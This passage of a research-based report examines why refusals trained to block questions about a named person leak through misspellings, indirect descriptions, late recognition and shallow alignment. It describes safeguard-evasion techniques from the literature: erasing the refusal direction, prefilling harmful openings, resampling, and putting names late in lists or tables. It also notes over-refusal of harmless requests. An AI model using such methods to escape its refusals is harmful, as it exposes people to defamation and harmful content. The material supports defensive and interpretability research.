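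Variants of even very famous names give mixed results. Ferrando and colleagues show the unknown-name feature of the smaller Gemma 2 model responding to "Michael Joordan". Yona and colleagues tried misspellings and other variants of "Barack Obama" in Qwen2.5-7B, and most led to the same neuron in the third layer as the correct name. These are single examples from different models, and they measure different things. The Qwen neuron relates to one person's identity, while the Gemma feature indicates only that a name seems unfamiliar.

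Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues (2026) provide much broader evidence in *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*. They built questions about 14,672 facts using Wikipedia's redirects, which send readers from an alternative name to the right article. Each of the 15,888 pairs of questions asked for the same fact under two names. They tested 13 models, checking whether the answer changed from right to wrong or the reverse.

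| Change to the name | Example | How consistent the answers were |
|---|---|---|
| Punctuation, accents and other small spelling differences | "J M Coetzee" for "J. M. Coetzee" | Most consistent |
| Common errors | "Stan Covaleski" for "Stan Coveleski" | Generally in between |
| Other names and abbreviations | "Jack Back" for the DJ David Guetta | Least consistent |

Pythia-12B, an older open model, gave Coetzee's birthplace correctly with or without full stops in his initials. It identified Coveleski as a baseball player but both Covaleski and Jack Back as actors. In several model families, larger models tended to be more consistent, but none was perfect. An exact text filter, by contrast, would miss both "J M Coetzee" and "Jack Back".

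Nishida and colleagues also counted how often names appeared in the training text of ten of the models. A model was more likely to know a fact about a person if the name used in the question was common in that text, and also if the person's other names were. The links were weak (for Pythia-12B, correlations of 0.07 and 0.14, each after allowing for the other factor), but they suggest that a person's different names partly share the same stored facts. If so, a refusal taught under one name might partly carry over to another. But fine-tuning on a few hundred examples may not work like training on billions of words, so these results are only a reason to test whether refusals carry over.

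If the model does not connect "Brain Hodd" with Hood, a blocked person, the misspelled name will not trigger the refusal, but it will not bring up facts about him either. A misspelling leaks stored information only when it is close enough to the real name to bring up the facts but too different to trigger the refusal. None of these studies measures how often that happens.

A model can invent a story about someone without recognising their name. In "What did Brain Hodd do at Note Printing Australia?", the person's name is misspelled, but the company's name is intact and can lead the model to the bribery scandal. A model that tends to guess may then say that Hodd was one of the culprits, and a reader will know who is meant. A tester who checks only whether the model recognised the name would miss this.

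### Real names that models overlook

A system can also fail before it works out who is meant, by not recognising that a word is a name. In *Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?*, Pham, Kairouz and colleagues (2025) collected more than 12,000 real names one letter away from the name of a place, organisation, syndrome, mineral or bacterium. Albanir, for example, is a Brazilian name close to "Albania". They put each name into five short texts that could plausibly be about either a person or a thing, making roughly 60,000 test cases, and asked 12 models to pick out the personal information. They used 200 common American first names for comparison.

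The best model, GPT-5-mini, found 82% of the unusual names on average across the five groups, and the worst, Gemini 1.5 Pro, found 47%. Eleven of the 12 models found at least 96% of the common names. The table shows the share of names found by three of the stronger models that Pham and colleagues tested.

| One letter away from | GPT-5-mini | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A place | 98% | 97% | 87% |
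| An organisation | 65% | 68% | 59% |
| A syndrome | 97% | 87% | 82% |
| A mineral | 58% | 47% | 12% |
| A bacterium | 93% | 89% | 71% |
| Common first names, for comparison | 99.6% | 99.3% | 97.4% |

The texts were deliberately hard. One mentions "traces of Adomite at the work site", where Adomite is a surname that resembles "adamite", a mineral. In a survey, 204 volunteers recognised about two-thirds of a selection of names that models often miss. The error rates are therefore closer to a worst case than to what an ordinary user would see. Newer models generally did better than their predecessors.

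In the test, models only had to decide whether a word was a person's name, not identify the person. The test is most relevant to general rules, such as telling a guard model to block private details about any individual. Under such a rule, people with unusual names may get less protection. The task is easier when the guard model has a list of people to protect and "Albanir" is on it.

Pham and colleagues also tested the prompts behind Clio, an Anthropic tool that summarises users' conversations with Claude and should leave names out. When the conversation included a request to keep the name intact "even if it looks like a typo", the share of summaries that included the name rose from 3.9% to 18.2% for unusual names and stayed at about 7.6% for common ones. The request was meant for the chatbot, but it also affected the model writing the summary. A user's request to preserve a misspelling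 could affect a guard model in the same way, if the guard reads the whole message.

### Descriptions and the reversal curse

When a prompt describes a person without naming them, the model has to identify the person from the description, such as Brian Hood from "the mayor of Hepburn Shire". It may be unable to do this if it has learned the connection only from the name to the description.

Berglund and colleagues named this failure the reversal curse in 2023 and summed it up as learning "A is B" without learning "B is A". *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) gives a more careful definition. Training presents a fact A R B, where R is a relation between A and B. The reversed question gives B and the inverse relation, R⁻¹, and asks for A. For example, if the fact is that Brian Hood (A) was in 2005 the chief financial officer of (R) Note Printing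 Australia (B), the reversed question is who held that post at the company in 2005. The inverse must follow from the fact. "Brian Hood is an Australian" does not determine the answer to "Which Australian?", so a model that fails to answer with his name has made no error.

The reversal curse follows from training models to predict the next token. Training on a sentence that begins with Hood's name and ends with his employer makes a model more likely to produce the employer after the name, but doesn't train it to produce the name after the employer.

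Researchers have found ways to reduce the problem. Masked diffusion models, for example, learn to fill in blanks anywhere in a text instead of always predicting the next word. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, compared two fill-in-the-blank training methods on four sets of reversal questions. The models learned to answer the questions only when training explicitly made them predict the entity that the reversed question asks for. Even then, their activations suggested that they had stored the two directions as separate entries rather than as one shared fact.

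To teach a model to refuse questions about Hood, a company would typically train it on examples with his name in the question and a refusal in the answer. These teach the model to refuse after seeing the name, but not to produce the name from a description. The results of Coda-Forno and colleagues suggest that such examples will not help the model identify Hood when a question describes him only as the former finance chief of the banknote printer, although their experiments concerned facts and not refusals.

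The reversal curse matters less for prominent people, because the training text usually gives the name first in some places and the description first in others. After 2023, for example, many news articles began by referring to "an Australian mayor" and named him afterwards. The date of the training data also matters. A model can work out that "the activist who sued Meta over its chatbot in 2025" is Robby Starbuck only if it has learned about the suit.

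A model can give an unsafe answer about a person it hasn't identified. It may have learned from the news that a finance chief at Note Printing Australia had a part in the bribery case, without linking this to Brian Hood's name. It could then describe his part, correctly or not, while its activations contain nothing specific to Hood. A refusal that depends on recognising him would not be triggered, just as a text filter isn't triggered when an answer omits the name.

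### Two-step recall and late recognition

After a model identifies a person from a description, it usually has to retrieve a fact about them. To answer "What did the mayor of Hepburn Shire do before he entered politics?", it must first identify Hood and then retrieve his earlier career. Researchers call the unstated person or thing that links the two steps, here Hood, the bridge entity.

Lindsey and colleagues observed this in Claude 3.5 Haiku with the phrase "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which together with features for "capital" led to "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with those for California, Claude answered "Sacramento", so it was using the intermediate step. They also found a parallel shortcut from Dallas towards Austin. Such shortcuts are a problem for a refusal based on identity, because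 they can lead from a description to a fact without activating features for the person.

A trained refusal can itself be the second step. The model has to get from "the mayor of Hepburn Shire" to Hood, and then from Hood to declining. A company that trains the refusal using only his name teaches the second link separately from the first. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) finds that models often fail to combine facts they learned separately unless they write out the intermediate step. It suggests that this happens because a model learns to represent the intermediate entity as an answer to produce, and that representation may not work as the starting point for another lookup. If refusals behave like facts here, one taught under Hood's name will often fail when a user describes him instead of naming him.

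Timing is another possible problem. *Hopping Too Late* (2024) reports that lower layers find the bridge entity and upper layers then use it to find the answer. Some questions fail, apparently because the model identifies the bridge entity only after the layers that hold the next fact. To test this, the researchers fed activations from later layers back into earlier ones, a method they call back-patching, and the correct answer often appeared. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) finds a similar order in the model it examines, with the change from finding the bridge entity to finding the answer at layer 5.

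A name in the question can activate a person's features within the first few layers, while a description may do so only much later. This suggests that if fine-tuning has tied a refusal to the early activations, recognition from a description may come too late to trigger it. The two-step experiments measured answers to factual questions, so they show that late recognition can make a lookup fail, but the idea that it can also prevent a refusal is still an inference.

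There are good reasons to doubt that the model identifies the person too late to refuse. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) finds that models often don't work through the steps in order. On four-step questions, researchers could read the final answer from a Llama 3 model's activations at an earlier layer than the first bridge entity. If there is no fixed order, "too late" has no clear meaning. The decision to refuse may also come near the end of the network, which would leave time for a person identified halfway through to affect it. In Qwen3-1.7B, Kazei found that upcoming refusals were easiest to tell apart from upcoming wrong answers in the deepest layer. Those refusals were about recent events, though, and a refusal about a person could work differently.

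For late recognition to cause a leak, it would also have to harm the refusal more than the recall of facts. If the model identifies Hood too late to look up anything about him, it can't reveal what it has stored under his name. It would have to reach the facts another way, such as through a direct link from "mayor of Hepburn Shire" to "whistleblower", and have no similar link to the refusal. This is plausible because news articles repeatedly mention a person's office and deeds together, while the refusal examples may contain only the name.

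Back-patching offers a fairly direct test. Researchers could teach a model to refuse questions about an invented person by name, then ask about that person by description. If the model answered, they could copy the activation that identifies the person from a late layer into an early one. If the model then refused, that would suggest late recognition had been the problem. If it still answered, the link between the person and the refusal was probably too narrow.

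Late recognition should be less of a problem when a model reasons in writing before it answers, as many current models do. Once the model has written "the mayor of Hepburn Shire was Brian Hood", it processes the name from the first layer onwards, just as it would if a user had typed it. This can trigger a refusal that depends on early recognition, even if the original question did not. The models most exposed to late recognition are those that answer at once and those whose written reasoning never mentions the name.

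## The refusal direction inside the model

After a model recognises Brian Hood, it has to turn that recognition into a refusal. In many open models, the last part of this process looks fairly simple. Refused and answered requests differ along one main direction in the space of activations, and the further a request lies along this "refusal direction", the more likely the model is to refuse. If refusals about people use the same direction, the strength of a trained block on Hood depends on how reliably recognising him moves the request along it. Almost all the evidence comes from refusals of harmful requests, so it is far from certain that refusals about people work this way.

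### The difference between two averages

The idea comes from Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They studied 13 open chat models with between 1.8 billion and 72 billion weights. They gave each model 128 harmful instructions and 128 harmless ones, and recorded its activations at the marker tokens that chat software adds after the user's text, just before the answer begins. For each layer and marker token, they averaged the activations of each group and took the difference:

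r = (average activation for harmful requests) − (average activation for harmless requests)

Dividing r by its length gives r̂, a direction of length 1. The score of a new request with activation x is the dot product r̂ · x, found by multiplying each number in r̂ by the matching number in x and adding the results. A high score means that x lies far along r̂.

Each combination of layer and marker token gives a slightly different r. For each model, the researchers kept the r that best controlled refusals on a separate set of requests and had little effect on the model's other behaviour.

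The researchers then erased the direction from the activations of running models, so that every score was zero. The models mostly stopped refusing a set of 100 harmful instructions, nearly all of which they had refused before. Llama 3 8B, which normally declined to defame anyone, wrote a defamatory article on request claiming that a US president was addicted to heroin. When the researchers instead added r to the activations, the models refused harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

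This two-way result is much stronger evidence than a correlation, because it shows that changing the score changes what the model does. But the researchers compared harmful requests with harmless ones. The models refused nearly all the harmful requests and answered nearly all the harmless ones, so r could reflect a judgment that the request is harmful, a decision to refuse, or both. The difference matters for Hood because asking what a mayor did in a bribery case is not harmful. Even in the defamation example, Llama refused because of the kind of request, and it would presumably have declined to defame anyone else too.

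### A worked example with two numbers

Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show how a block on Hood could let some requests about him through. Suppose the first number is large when the text is clearly about Hood and the second is large when a request is harmful. A company has trained the model to refuse both kinds of request. Refused requests have an average activation of (4, 4) and answered requests an average of (1, 0). The difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, so the unit direction is (0.6, 0.8). Suppose also that the model refuses whenever the score is above 2.

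| Request | Activation | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A question that names Brian Hood | (5, 0) | 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 0 = 3 | Refusal |
| The same question about "the mayor of Hepburn Shire" | (2, 0) | 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 0 = 1.2 | Answer |
| A question about a plumber called Brian Hood | (4, 0) | 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 0 = 2.4 | Refusal |
| A request for instructions for making a weapon | (0, 4) | 0.6 × 0 + 0.8 × 4 = 3.2 | Refusal |

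The refusal direction works, but the description points to Hood too weakly to trigger a refusal. The weapon request scores about the same as the question that names Hood, but for a different reason.

The company could try to stop the leak by lowering the threshold to 1. The model would then refuse the description, but it would also refuse a question about some other Australian mayor at (1.8, 0), which scores 1.08. Strengthening the direction has the same drawback, because adding one unit of r̂ to every activation raises every score by 1, which is equivalent to lowering the threshold by 1. To stop the leak without refusing the other question, further training would have to move the description itself, say to (4, 0), and leave the other question where it is.

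Ordinary models have no fixed threshold for refusal, and a higher score only makes a refusal more likely. In *Refusal Tokens*, Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) built a model with one. They trained Llama 3 8B to begin each refusal with one special token and each ordinary answer with another, then set the probability above which the model would produce the refusal token. When asked when George Orwell wrote *The Invisible Man*, the model pointed out at a low threshold that H. G. Wells wrote it, but answered "1952" at a high threshold. Raising the threshold led to fewer mistaken refusals but more missed ones, as in the toy case.

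### One direction or several

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, challenged the claim that there is only one such direction. They started from a random direction, rather than subtracting averages, and adjusted it step by step until adding it caused refusals and removing it prevented them without changing answers to harmless requests. In Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models, they found cones of directions that worked. A cone contains every mixture of a few basic directions in amounts of zero or more. In the toy case, if (1, 0), (0, 1) and every direction between them, such as (0.6, 0.8), controlled refusals, they would form a two-dimensional cone. All the models they tested had cones of up to five dimensions, although the directions in the larger cones worked less reliably.

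A model with several refusal directions may not have several separate refusal mechanisms. The usual measure of how far two directions agree is their cosine, the dot product of the two after scaling each to length 1. It is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. When Wollschläger and colleagues removed one of two directions at right angles, the other also became weaker in later layers, because each layer mixes the numbers it receives. They therefore looked for directions whose removal left the others unchanged at every layer they checked, and found several that still controlled refusals, though each was weaker than the original direction. In Gemma 2 2B, removing four or more of them together prevented refusals more often than removing the single direction found by Arditi and colleagues' method.

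In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) calculated a separate refusal direction for each of 11 sets of requests, including hate speech, help with crimes, questions too incomplete to answer, and requests that treat the model as if it had a body. In Gemma 2 9B, most pairs of directions had cosines of 0.4 to 0.6, and a few were nearly at right angles. Strengthening any of them still had much the same effect on how often Gemma refused. At the settings the researchers report, it refused 92–100% of the requests it should refuse and 93–100% of the harmless ones. The wording of the refusals differed, with some directions producing moral objections and others producing reminders that the model is not human or short expressions of confusion.

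Removing the directions had less consistent effects. Removing a direction built from a mixture of all 11 sets turned 70–87% of refusals into answers, depending on the model, but for most directions built from a single set the figure was below 25%. So there seem to be many ways to trigger a refusal, but preventing refusals in general seems to require removing something that the different kinds share. Joad and colleagues examined this shared part with sparse autoencoders and found a small core of features common to all the sets, along with many specific to one subject or style.

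Other recent work is also divided on whether different kinds of refusal share one mechanism. Tucker and Leon (2026), in *Domain-Specificity of Refusal Representations in Large Language Models*, compared refusal directions from different fields of knowledge and concluded that one direction serves them all. *Refusal Steering* (2025), however, reports reducing a Qwen model's refusals on politically sensitive questions about China while keeping a 99% score on a test of harmful requests. That would be hard to do if both kinds of refusal depended on exactly the same mechanism. Jain and colleagues gave each of five kinds of refusal its own token and could usually suppress one kind with little effect on the rest.

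A strong refusal signal may also fail to affect the answer. In *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, Zhong and Li (2026) pushed Llama 3.1 8B's activations towards a compliant personality, and its refusal rate fell from 97% to 2%. Adding the refusal direction back in late layers partly restored refusals, but adding it in early layers did not. They conclude that the model's personality controls whether a decision to refuse leads to a written refusal.

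Refusals probably share a common core but also differ in ways that a single direction doesn't capture. Treating refusal as one direction is a good approximation for causing refusals but a poorer one for explaining them. Most of these experiments used open models with fewer than 15 billion weights, so the largest commercial models may work differently.

### Judging harm and deciding to refuse

Zhao, Huang and colleagues, in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025), dealt with the ambiguity in the original comparison by studying harmful requests that a model answered and harmless ones that it refused. At the last token of the user's text, the activations for these requests grouped by whether the request was harmful, even though the model went on to answer the harmful ones. At the last marker token before the answer, they grouped by whether the model refused.

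The researchers then calculated a harm direction from the user's last token and compared it with the refusal direction. Adding either one made models refuse harmless requests. To separate their effects, the researchers appended a question asking whether the prompt could cause harm, with "Certainly" for yes and "No" for no. Adding the harm direction to a harmless request changed the model's answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". The refusal direction can therefore produce a refusal without making the model treat the request as harmful.

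Two studies found a similar separation in other models. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports a cosine of 0.16 between the harm and refusal directions in GPT-OSS, an open reasoning model from OpenAI. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) examined a multilingual model, in which the cosine between the harm direction and the change that accompanies a refusal stayed within 0.10 of zero. That model detected harm in its middle layers, in a form common to several languages, and the change that produces the refusal was largest in the late layers.

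A model can refuse a polite question about Hood without treating it as dangerous, which is moderately good news for anyone who wants to block questions about a person. But the model's harm judgment doesn't support this kind of block. A weapon request in unfamiliar wording may still register as harmful and be refused for that reason. A reworded question about Hood's career looks as harmless as one about anyone else's, so only the connection that training made specifically for him can trigger a refusal.

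Models also seem to differ in what normally leads them to refuse. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* compares four models. Refusals depended on harm in two of them, although the evidence for GPT-OSS is only correlational. In a third, they depended on moral content more broadly, and the result for the fourth was unclear. The same refusal examples for Hood might therefore generalise differently across models.

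### Whether "I don't know" uses the same direction

A company that wants its model to stay silent about Hood can train it to say that it can't discuss him or that it doesn't know who he is. These replies look alike to the user, and three studies from autumn 2026 compared the activations behind them. In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) wrote 213 sets of questions in which the unanswerable and forbidden ones shared a topic and a form. In *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models*, Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026) derived a "don't know" direction from questions with missing evidence, false premises or no mathematical solution. In *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026) used questions about invented people and things.

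| Study | Models | Cosine between "don't know" and safety refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Itai and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | 0.19 |
| Lim and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B, Gemma 3 12B | 0.25–0.68 |
| Son and colleagues | Two versions each of Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B | 0.70–0.79 |

The choice of questions probably explains much of this spread. Son and colleagues matched their questions closely and reported the layer where the two directions were most similar. Itai and colleagues compared trivia about invented things with harmful instructions, which differ in many other ways, and took the two directions from different layers. None of the three found the directions identical or completely unrelated.

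The two directions produced clearly different wording. Lim and colleagues asked Llama who had children with both Julius Caesar and Mark Antony, a question that describes Cleopatra without naming her and that the model normally answers. Adding the "don't know" direction produced a reply that there was no record of any such person, while adding the refusal direction produced the reply "I can't provide information on that." Across the three models, 87–96% of the valid replies produced by the "don't know" direction cited missing knowledge or a false premise, and at least 96% of those produced by the refusal direction cited safety.

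The two kinds of reply still affect each other. When Lim and colleagues weakened the "don't know" direction, which they had taken entirely from harmless questions, the models answered 72–100% of 100 harmful requests that they had almost always refused. Removing the part that overlaps with the refusal direction made this effect much smaller in Qwen and Gemma but not in Llama, so the overlap cannot fully explain it. Itai and colleagues give only one example of the reverse. When they asked Qwen3-4B who played a nonexistent character in a real film, it normally said it couldn't recall such a character. With the harm direction weakened, it named a made-up actress.

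Son and colleagues suggest that the decision to refuse forms in a model before the reason for refusing does. In their models, the signals for "don't know" and "not allowed" stayed close together through most of the layers and separated sharply in the last few. A simple classifier trained to tell forbidden requests from permitted ones was also right 80–86% of the time at telling unanswerable questions from answerable ones. A classifier trained on the questions and tested on the requests was right only 58–63% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. So safety refusals seem to rely more than "don't know" refusals on the signal the two share. If that also applies to questions about people, "I can't discuss him" might survive rewording differently from "I don't know him", and testers should not treat the two as interchangeable.

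### The link from a person to the signal

Nobody seems to have published a measurement of the refusal direction for refusals taught about a particular named person. The nearest test of existing refusals uses questions by Son and colleagues on 20 topics, one of which is access to personal data. Templates for that topic include "How can I find the phone number for [target]?", where the target is either fictional or real and sensitive. But these questions test refusals to give out a kind of information rather than refusals about a particular person, and the main results combine them with the other 19 topics.

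Work on unlearning comes closer to connecting particular subjects with a refusal. In *LUNAR*, Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2025) retrained part of a model so that questions about chosen subjects, mostly invented people and companies, produced activations like those of questions it already declined. Those were either harmful requests or questions about made-up things, such as imaginary countries. The retraining was meant to leave the activations for other questions unchanged. When a user asked for the date of a contract between two of the invented companies, the retrained model replied that it could not determine the date. Most of the models treated with older methods gave a wrong date, and one still gave the right date. *ASRU* (2026) applies a similar idea to models that also process images.

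These results make it plausible that a refusal about a person can use signals the model already has. They provide less evidence about indirect reference, because the contract question includes the exact names of both companies. A correct refusal there doesn't show what would happen if the user described the companies instead.

If many triggers feed one shared signal, the weak point for a person like Hood is likely to be the link from him to that signal. Every refusal of a harmful request in training reinforces the signal, but the link may depend on a few hundred examples that all contain his name. A model can also have the relevant information and fail to act on it. A post on the forum LessWrong, *abstention geometry knowledge and behaviour are dissociable*, reports that a simple classifier could tell with 97.4% accuracy from Llama 3.1 8B's activations whether a question was answerable, yet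 the model declined only 24.4% of the unanswerable ones. Similarly, a model could correctly identify Hood from a description and still answer.

A company that finds such a leak would gain little by making the model more inclined to refuse in general. Joad and colleagues found that strengthening any of the directions they tested increased refusals of harmless requests along with the wanted ones. More varied training examples look more promising. These would include descriptions of Hood that the model should refuse and questions about namesakes and other mayors that it should answer. Jain and colleagues found that adding borderline harmless questions to the training data gave a better balance between wanted and mistaken refusals, even with only about one such question for every ten refusals. They did not test this on requests about named people.

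Testers can also use the shared signal to find out where a block fails. In the experiment suggested earlier for back-patching, which describes an invented person without giving the name, researchers could measure both the recognition features and the refusal score. If the model answers and recognition is weak, it has not identified the person. If recognition is strong but the refusal score is low, the link between recognition and refusal has failed. If both are high and the model still answers, the refusal signal has failed to change the output, as happened when Zhong and Li changed the model's personality.

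## Why refusal depends on the first words of the answer

In many models, safety training mainly affects the first few tokens of an answer, which researchers call shallow alignment. It makes an answer to a harmful request very likely to open with a refusal, but hardly changes how the model continues an answer that has opened in some other way. If refusals about people work like this, a block on Brian Hood could depend as much on how the answer begins as on whether the model recognises him. Nearly all the evidence comes from harmful requests, so applying it to names is mostly inference.

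### The gap between trained and untrained models

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) compared the chat versions of Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B with their base versions, which had learned to predict text but had no safety training. They gave the models 330 harmful instructions and had GPT-4 judge the answers. The chat version of Llama began 96.1% of its answers with the refusal phrases "I cannot" or "I apologize", and the chat version of Gemma began 96.7% with "I am unable".

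The researchers then made the base models begin their answers with phrases like these and continue from there. Without a set opening, the Llama base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions and the Gemma one to 85.4%. When the answer opened with a refusal, the rates fell to 2.1–16.4% for Llama and 1.0–14.1% for Gemma, depending on the phrase. "I apologize, but I cannot" worked best for both. These models had not been trained to refuse, but they had learned from ordinary text that people who write "I cannot" rarely go on to do what they were asked. Safety training could therefore get most of its effect by making a few opening words likely.

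To find out whether it does, Qi and colleagues had another model write harmful answers to the same instructions. They fed these answers to the chat and base versions and compared the two versions' predictions at every position. Their measure was KL divergence, which expresses the gap between two probability distributions as one number:

D = sum over all possible next tokens x of P(x) × ln(P(x) / Q(x))

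Here P(x) is the chat model's probability for token x and Q(x) is the base model's. D is 0 when the two models agree exactly. Suppose only two tokens are possible, one that starts a refusal and one that starts a harmful answer. If the chat model gives the refusal token 95% and the base model gives it 10%, then D = 0.95 × ln(9.5) + 0.05 × ln(0.056), or about 2. If, at a later position, the chat model gives the refusal token 11% and the base model gives it 10%, D is about 0.0005.

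In the real models, the gap was much larger over the first few tokens than later on, so a chat model that was well into a harmful answer made nearly the same predictions as a model without safety training. When the researchers supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the Llama chat model produced harmful content 42.1% of the time. With 40 tokens, it did so 57.0% of the time.

Newer models have the same weakness. *Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell and colleagues, 2025) found that 25 tokens of a harmful answer cut refusals from nearly 100% to below 10% in several open models, including OpenAI's gpt-oss. The refusal rate of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 fell more slowly, dropping below 25% after 100 tokens. Refusals also come early in diffusion models, which don't write from left to right. *Beyond Token Positions* (2026) reports that words such as "sorry" appeared mostly in the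 first 8% of the generation steps and the first 2–8% of the positions.

### Why training changes so little after the opening

Qi and colleagues attribute this dependence on the first words to the training examples. People who write example answers don't start explaining how to build a bomb and then refuse halfway through. Reinforcement learning, which rewards or penalises answers the model produces, doesn't correct this. Once the model reliably opens with a refusal, it almost never produces an answer that opens any other way, so training has almost no such answers to penalise.

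*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) adds a mathematical reason. Training changes the weights most where the model predicts badly. After "I cannot", even a base model predicts the rest of a refusal fairly well, so the later tokens contribute little to learning. The researchers prove that training must concentrate on the opening, but the proof assumes that the model becomes almost certain of each later token. In the two Llama models they measured, the probability of the next token rose sharply after the first few positions and then levelled off at around 0.5. The explanation is plausible, but the real effect is weaker than the one in the proof.

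A shallow refusal can look perfect in testing. The probability of a whole answer is the probability of its first token multiplied by the probability of the rest given that token. As an extreme case, Qi and colleagues imagine a model that gives the first token of a harmful answer a probability of 0 and the rest a probability of 1. The product is 0, so a tester who asks plain questions will never see the harmful answer. But if that first token is supplied some other way, the model will produce the rest.

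Suppose a model has started a biography of Hood and has a 0.1% chance of switching to a refusal at each token. Its chance of refusing within 100 tokens is about 9.5% (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰). Within 500 tokens the chance is 39%, but the user may have read most of the biography by then. To have a 95% chance of refusing within 20 tokens, the model would need a chance of about 14% at each token. In reality the chance varies from token to token, but late refusals do seem to be very rare. *Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe* (Yuan, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) tested Llama 3 8B on 800 disguised harmful requests. The model refused 480 of them, and 478 of those refusals began within the first five tokens.

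Chance also affects how an answer opens. If a model opens with a refusal 95% of the time, a user who asks the same question ten times has a 40% chance of getting at least one answer that opens differently, and the model will probably finish that answer. Qi and colleagues found that changing only the settings that control how randomly the model picks tokens led the Llama chat model to give harmful answers to 54.9% of the instructions.

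### Tables, translations and names that come late

If a company's training examples were all plain questions, they may have made a refusal likely only where the model would otherwise have begun its answer with an ordinary sentence. An answer to "Who is Brian Hood?" usually begins that way, and "I can't discuss him" is a natural opening. But a table of events in the banknote bribery case begins with column headings, and a translation of a news article begins with the article's first sentence in another language.

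For example, training might make the model open with a refusal for 95% of plain questions about Hood but only 30% of requests for a table. If the chance of a later refusal is 9.5%, as in the example above, about 5% of the plain questions and 63% of the table requests would get at least 100 tokens of answer. These figures are invented, and nobody seems to have measured the real ones for a named person.

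When a user asks for a list, a blocked name can come up partway through a legitimate answer, a problem that harmful requests mostly don't raise. A model asked for ten Australian whistleblowers may not reach Hood until the fourth entry. Refusing at the first token makes sense for bomb instructions, because the request itself is objectionable, but here it would be over-blocking. To keep the block, the model has to act in the middle of its answer, which shallow training doesn't teach. Ideally it would leave Hood out and continue the list, because refusing at the fourth entry would also deprive the user of the remaining six.

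The model may well recognise Hood when it reaches his name, but that may not be enough to trigger a refusal. Zhang and colleagues found that signs of harm were much easier to read from a model's activations at the marker tokens that normally come before an answer than at the last word it had written. Arditi and colleagues also measured the refusal direction at such markers. If refusals about Hood also depend on these markers, his name could appear in the fourth entry without triggering one.

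Two studies of unlearning give some support for applying this to names and facts about people. *Decoupling Knowledge Forgetting and Refusal Learning in MLLM Unlearning* (2026), which examines models that process both images and text, found that a model instructed to treat an answer as unknown still tended to complete it once part of it had been written. By analogy, a model that has written "Brian" in a list is likely to continue with "Hood". *RWKU* (2024) tested models that had been trained to forget 200 real, famous people. The models revealed more when filling in a blank or responding to adversarial prompts than when answering plain questions. Some of the adversarial prompts influenced how the answer began, and a blank calls for a bare word instead of a sentence. But a sentence with a blank may simply resemble the original training text more closely, so the result doesn't isolate the effect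 of the opening.

A text filter doesn't depend on how an answer begins. ChatGPT's filter would probably have stopped "Brian Hood" in the fourth entry, in a table cell or in a translation that kept the Latin spelling, even in mid-sentence. *Incomplete Prompt Jailbreaks in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that models tend to finish a sentence before they begin to refuse. For someone in Hood's position, that sentence can contain the whole libel. The filter loses its advantage when the entry describes him without naming him, and a model that could refuse late would then do better.

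### Training models to refuse later

Qi and colleagues gave the Llama chat model further training so that it would refuse even after starting a harmful answer. They used 256 examples, each consisting of a harmful instruction, a harmful answer and a refusal. Half the time, the model was trained to refuse straight away. The other half, it was trained to refuse after 1 to 100 tokens of the harmful answer. The researchers mixed in ordinary requests to keep the model useful. After this training, when the first 5 to 40 tokens of a harmful answer were supplied, the model produced harmful content 2.8–4.5% of the time, down from 42.1–57.0%. Its win rate against an older OpenAI model in a general test of helpfulness fell slightly, from 51.8% to 49.5%.

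This training works best in the situation the model was trained on. Lyu and colleagues further trained the same Llama model in three ways, then placed harmful text either at the start of an answer or partway through a refusal. The table shows how often the model went on to produce harmful content, as a range across harmful passages of 25 to 100 tokens.

| Further training | Harmful text at the start | Harmful text inside a refusal |
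|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusals | 75–84% | 77–86% |
| Recovery from a harmful start | 4–21% | 18–34% |
| Recovery from any position | 7–21% | 3–6% |

The first row shows that a safe opening gives little protection if the answer later becomes unsafe. For names, the last column probably matters more, because a person can be mentioned anywhere in an answer. If a company trained its model to recover only from the first sentence of a Hood biography, the model might still fail to recover when his name appears in the fourth entry of a list.

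Yuan and colleagues went further with DeRTa, which combines recovery examples with a second exercise in which the model learns to raise the probability of "sorry" at every position in a harmful answer. Across six kinds of attack, the method cut the success rate against Llama 3 70B from 70.6% to 8.8%, while the model's helpfulness score barely changed (81.9 to 81.4). When the model refused late, it usually stopped before revealing anything harmful. Counting partial leaks as successful attacks raised the success rate only to 9.5%.

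One of the six attacks resembles the problem of a name that appears late in the answer, because the harmful content emerges only as the model completes a computer program. Recovery examples alone did not reduce this attack's success rate, which went from 86% to 88%. The second exercise alone lowered it to 28%, and both together to 21.5%. This suggests that blocking Hood would require training the model to refuse at many positions in an answer and in many formats, although nobody seems to have tried it.

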